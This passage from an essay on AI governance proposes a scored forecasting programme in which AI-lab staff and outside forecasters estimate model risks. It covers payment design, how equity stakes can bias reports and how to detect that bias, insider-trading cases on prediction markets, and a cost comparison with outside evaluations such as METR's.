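The question about the pace of progress needs a formula fixed in advance, because anyone free to choose the analysis afterwards could settle the question either way. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capability index had recently grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

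The catastrophe questions ask, for example, how likely it is that an AI system will cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2037. The elicitor doesn't score them, because the Brier rule barely penalises errors about rare events and the money might come too late to matter. It publishes everyone's answers, and separately the answers of people who did well on the sensitive questions. The second set deserves slightly more trust, but ten settled questions are a short record, and an engineer who answered the sensitive questions honestly for the money has no such incentive on the catastrophe questions.

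### Who holds the answers and who sees them

The elicitor keeps the names and the individual answers. On the first day it publishes a digital fingerprint of the file of answers, a short code that would change if anyone later altered a forecast. The company pays for everything. Before it sees any answers, it deposits the most that participants could earn, so it can't cut their pay if it dislikes the forecasts. Everyone receives their money on 31 January 2028, even if their questions settled earlier.

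Three people decide how each question turned out. The company picks one, the elicitor picks another, and those two pick the third. All three earn a flat fee, search the company's logs themselves and don't see the forecasts until they have finished.

The company sees the average and spread of answers, separately for staff and outsiders, as soon as they are in, because a delay would be dangerous if staff expected an incident next month. The company never sees names, or averages for groups of fewer than ten. When the last question has settled, the elicitor publishes every forecast without names or reasons.

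The contract should let the company redact secrets but not block publication. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of its February risk report. It did let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow the company only to make redactions. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a natural body to request a programme like this. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should at least ask for an outside review of the next risk report.

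### What the budget buys

Each participant can earn up to $60,000, of which $50,000 depends on the sensitive questions. The maximum payout for sixty people is therefore $3.6 million, though with an average loss of 0.10 they would earn about $3.2 million. Settlement, software and lawyers might cost another $400,000, so the company should set aside $4 million.

Most of this money doesn't reward knowledge, since a participant who answers 50% to every question is certain to receive $45,000. The elicitor could lower everyone's fee by that amount, but people with bad scores would then owe money. If it forgave their debts, the rule would no longer be proper, as happened with the floor at zero in METR's 2025 productivity trial. Paying the outsiders less would save around $1 million, but then a gap between their answers and the staff's might come from the difference in pay.

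Suppose an engineer's shares lose $100 in value for every percentage point that the staff's average risk estimate rises. Raising her own estimate by a point raises the average by a fortieth of a point, so it costs her $2.50. With k at $5,000, the shading formula predicts that she will understate the risk by 2.5 points. The table shows what she reports if she believes the risk is 10%. It assumes that protecting bonuses from safety delays halves her stake.

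| What the company does | Her report |
|---|---|
| Sees only the staff average | 7.5% |
| Sees only the average and protects bonuses | 8.8% |
| Finds out what each person said | 0 |

If k were only $500, she would report 0 even if the company saw nothing but the average.

The company should also avoid counting how many people give estimates above an action threshold. If giving an estimate above a 10% threshold cost the engineer $250, she would report just under 10% whenever she believed the risk was between 10% and about 32%.

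Other distortions look smaller. If the company reduces the risk by half a point for each point in the average, the engineer's influence on the outcome gives her a reason to overstate the risk by about half a point. In theory, caution about money adds less than that if she has $100,000 in savings, but the dice experiment in Burkina Faso suggests that its effect could be much larger. The payments do little to reduce motivated belief.

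### Four signs of shading, and their innocent explanations

The easiest sign of dishonest reporting to spot is a bunch of reports just below an action threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and fifteen staff report between 8% and 9.9% while only one reports between 10% and 12%. They may honestly believe the risk is about 9%, but then outsiders who have seen the same evidence should bunch there too. Outsiders can also check reports against outcomes. Suppose staff bunch around 9% on each of ten independent questions. The chance that three or more of the events happen is about 5% if the true risks are 9%, and 62% if they are 30%. However, staff who know that outsiders look for bunching can scatter their false answers between 3% and 9%, so a smooth spread is weak evidence of honesty.

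A single figure just below a threshold is hard to interpret. Brinsa reports a speed-up of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's indicators, which has a threshold of 2. That looks suspiciously convenient, but the true figure may simply be close to 2. METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, made its own estimate of 1.9 for the capability index.

Outsiders can also check whether staff and outside forecasters disagree only on questions where the employer has a stake. Suppose the two groups agree about the outside world, but on sensitive questions the staff average is 8% and the outside forecasters' average is 15%. Staff may know that engineers have already fixed the worst faults. If staff also differ from outside forecasters on the housekeeping questions, and turn out to be right, inside knowledge could explain the gap on sensitive questions too. The elicitor can then show both groups the same internal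 test results, which should shrink a gap caused by knowledge but not one caused by shares or loyalty.

A single developer would take too long to learn from outcomes which group is right. If the true risk is 15%, the elicitor needs about 400 independent questions to show that 15% is a better forecast than 8%. At ten sensitive questions a year, that would take forty years, so several developers would have to pool their results.

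A third warning sign is that answers fall after managers talk to staff. The elicitor keeps every version of each forecast with its date, so anyone can see whether the answers dropped after a meeting about the launch. A drop may have an innocent explanation, since the managers may only have passed on good news or cleared up a misunderstanding. When the risk is low, say 2%, honest corrections will mostly be downward, because there is more room for error above 2% than below it.

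To tell whether staff change their answers to correct mistakes or because they feel pressured, the elicitor contacts ten randomly chosen staff about each sensitive question, and about housekeeping questions with similarly low forecasts. If forecasts fall only after staff talk to managers, pressure is the more likely explanation. Honest corrections should also prove more accurate than the original forecasts once the questions are resolved. Nobody could have run these checks on Anthropic's one-sided follow-ups to the Opus 4.6 survey.

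Finally, staff may score well on neutral questions and badly on sensitive ones. If the sensitive questions are just harder, the outsiders' scores should get worse too, and the staff's errors should go in both directions. Errors that nearly always favour the company suggest bias. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the sensitive questions have ten times as much money at stake.

Bad scores don't show whether staff are lying or have convinced themselves of what they report, but the elicitor can learn something about this by varying the stake, k. For two of the sensitive questions, it randomly gives each person a k of $5,000 on one and $500 on the other, with the same fee for both. If the engineer with shares believes that both risks are 30%, she reports 27.5% at the higher stake and 5% at the lower one. A colleague who believes that both are 5%, and isn't shading, reports 5% for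 both. Since a higher stake can also make people more cautious, the elicitor should check whether the outsiders' answers change in the same way. The test makes the staff average less reliable on those two questions.

### Bets, wages and confidential information

Public prediction markets are unlikely to replace scored elicitation, because employees who bet on inside information can lose their jobs or face prosecution. The betting platforms Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with such information, claiming that their bets provide a useful signal, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information in connection with outside prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

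In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket using Google's internal data and made about $1.2 million. The wire fraud charge alone carries up to 20 years in prison. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the case.

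The law is unsettled. An appeals court overturned a similar conviction in 2025, holding that confidential business information counts as property under the wire fraud law only if it has independent economic value to the business (Sidley, *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited*, 2026). A commodities fraud charge avoids that problem, but it depends on whether bets like these are swaps, a kind of derivative that US regulators oversee. US law also has limited reach over trades made abroad (Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin, *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, 2026).

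An elicitation that the company has authorised should be much safer for staff, since they aren't taking its information without permission or winning money from strangers. But OpenAI's policy forbids employees from using confidential information for personal gain, and earning money from accurate inside forecasts arguably counts. A developer with a similar policy would need to write an exception. Its lawyers should also check whether regulators could treat a payment that depends on an event as a swap.

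Participants should agree not to bet on the company anywhere else, because a large bet is an outside stake as well as a legal risk. Traders could also profit from knowing the staff averages, for example by selling shares if staff see a 60% chance of a long delay to the next model. The outsiders, the panel and the elicitor's employees would therefore have to accept limits on trading until the averages are public.

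A company can't easily see what bets its staff make on their own phones, but Kalshi may soon make this easier. Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* reports that Kalshi plans to ask users who their employer is before they place sensitive bets, and has joined with a compliance company to let employers monitor their staff's bets. Kalshi also investigates suspicious trades. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and, by its own count, exceeded that number in the first three months of 2026.

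Employment law could make it harder to keep the scores secret. Payments for work usually count as wages, so the payroll department may need to know how much each person earned. A total for thirty questions reveals little about any one answer, but it shows who forecast badly. An outside payroll firm could handle the payments, and the contract should forbid managers from using the scores in appraisals or making anyone take part.

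### How much work the payment buys

At twenty minutes a question, the thirty scored questions take each person ten hours, or 400 hours for all forty staff. That is manageable, though the people who know most may be the hardest to spare. But in twenty minutes, people can do little more than write down what they already think.

Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, models how much further a payment encourages an expert to look. A weather forecaster can simulate the next day as often as he likes, at a cost of c each time. He stops when another simulation would cost more than it is likely to add to his pay. If the chance of rain is p and simulations are cheap, the Brier rule leads him to run about

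√(p(1 − p)k/c)

of them. To make him run twice as many, the elicitor has to multiply k by four. Doubling the number of simulations only reduces his typical error by about 30%, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much money.

Suppose an engineer can test a model for a fault in the same way, with k at $5,000. If she starts with no idea how likely the fault is, the first test is worth $139 to her. After eight tests without a failure, she puts the risk at 10%, and a ninth test is worth $3.72, or about one minute of her time at $200 an hour.

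Changing the scoring rule wouldn't help much. Noarov describes the rule that gets the most precise forecasts for a given average payment, but according to the formula for comparing rules, it would reduce the average error by only about a tenth compared with the Brier rule. Running a large batch of tests once and giving all sixty forecasters the results would cost the company less.

### Would outside evaluation be a better use of the money?

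The same $4 million could pay for about fifteen outside investigations the size of METR's investigation of Anthropic, if a year of one person's work costs $500,000. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with staff. That is just over half a year's work for one person.

Evaluators can run tests, read logs and ask people to explain their answers, whereas a forecast is only a number. They can also get useful evidence without knowing how much an engineer's shares are worth to her. The programme would need people with these skills anyway, because the panel would have to search the company's records to settle the sensitive questions.

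The main argument for asking staff is that they know things outsiders don't. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a basic problem for regulators. Developers know what data they used and how they trained their models, but trade secrecy often keeps regulators from finding out, and a limited number of tests always leaves some doubt. An engineer may also know that the colleague who built a safeguard doesn't trust it, which no evaluator would find in a log.

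Forecasts can also make secret evidence useful to the public. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take some of METR's conclusions on trust. A developer could publish its staff's average forecast without revealing the evidence behind it. Once the outcomes of enough forecasts were known, readers could use the staff's track record to decide how much to trust the next forecast.

But building that record would take years, and inside knowledge may be less decisive than it sounds. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what it meant.

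A developer with no outside evaluation should probably pay for one first. A developer that already has evaluators could let them run a smaller programme, with five sensitive questions and ten others, for at most $1.8 million in payments. The sensitive questions should cover things that outsiders can't measure, such as whether a promised safeguard will be ready before launch. The evaluators could also use the answers to decide what to examine next. For example, if staff put a risk at 25% and outsiders put it at 5%, it would be worth an evaluator spending a week to find out why.
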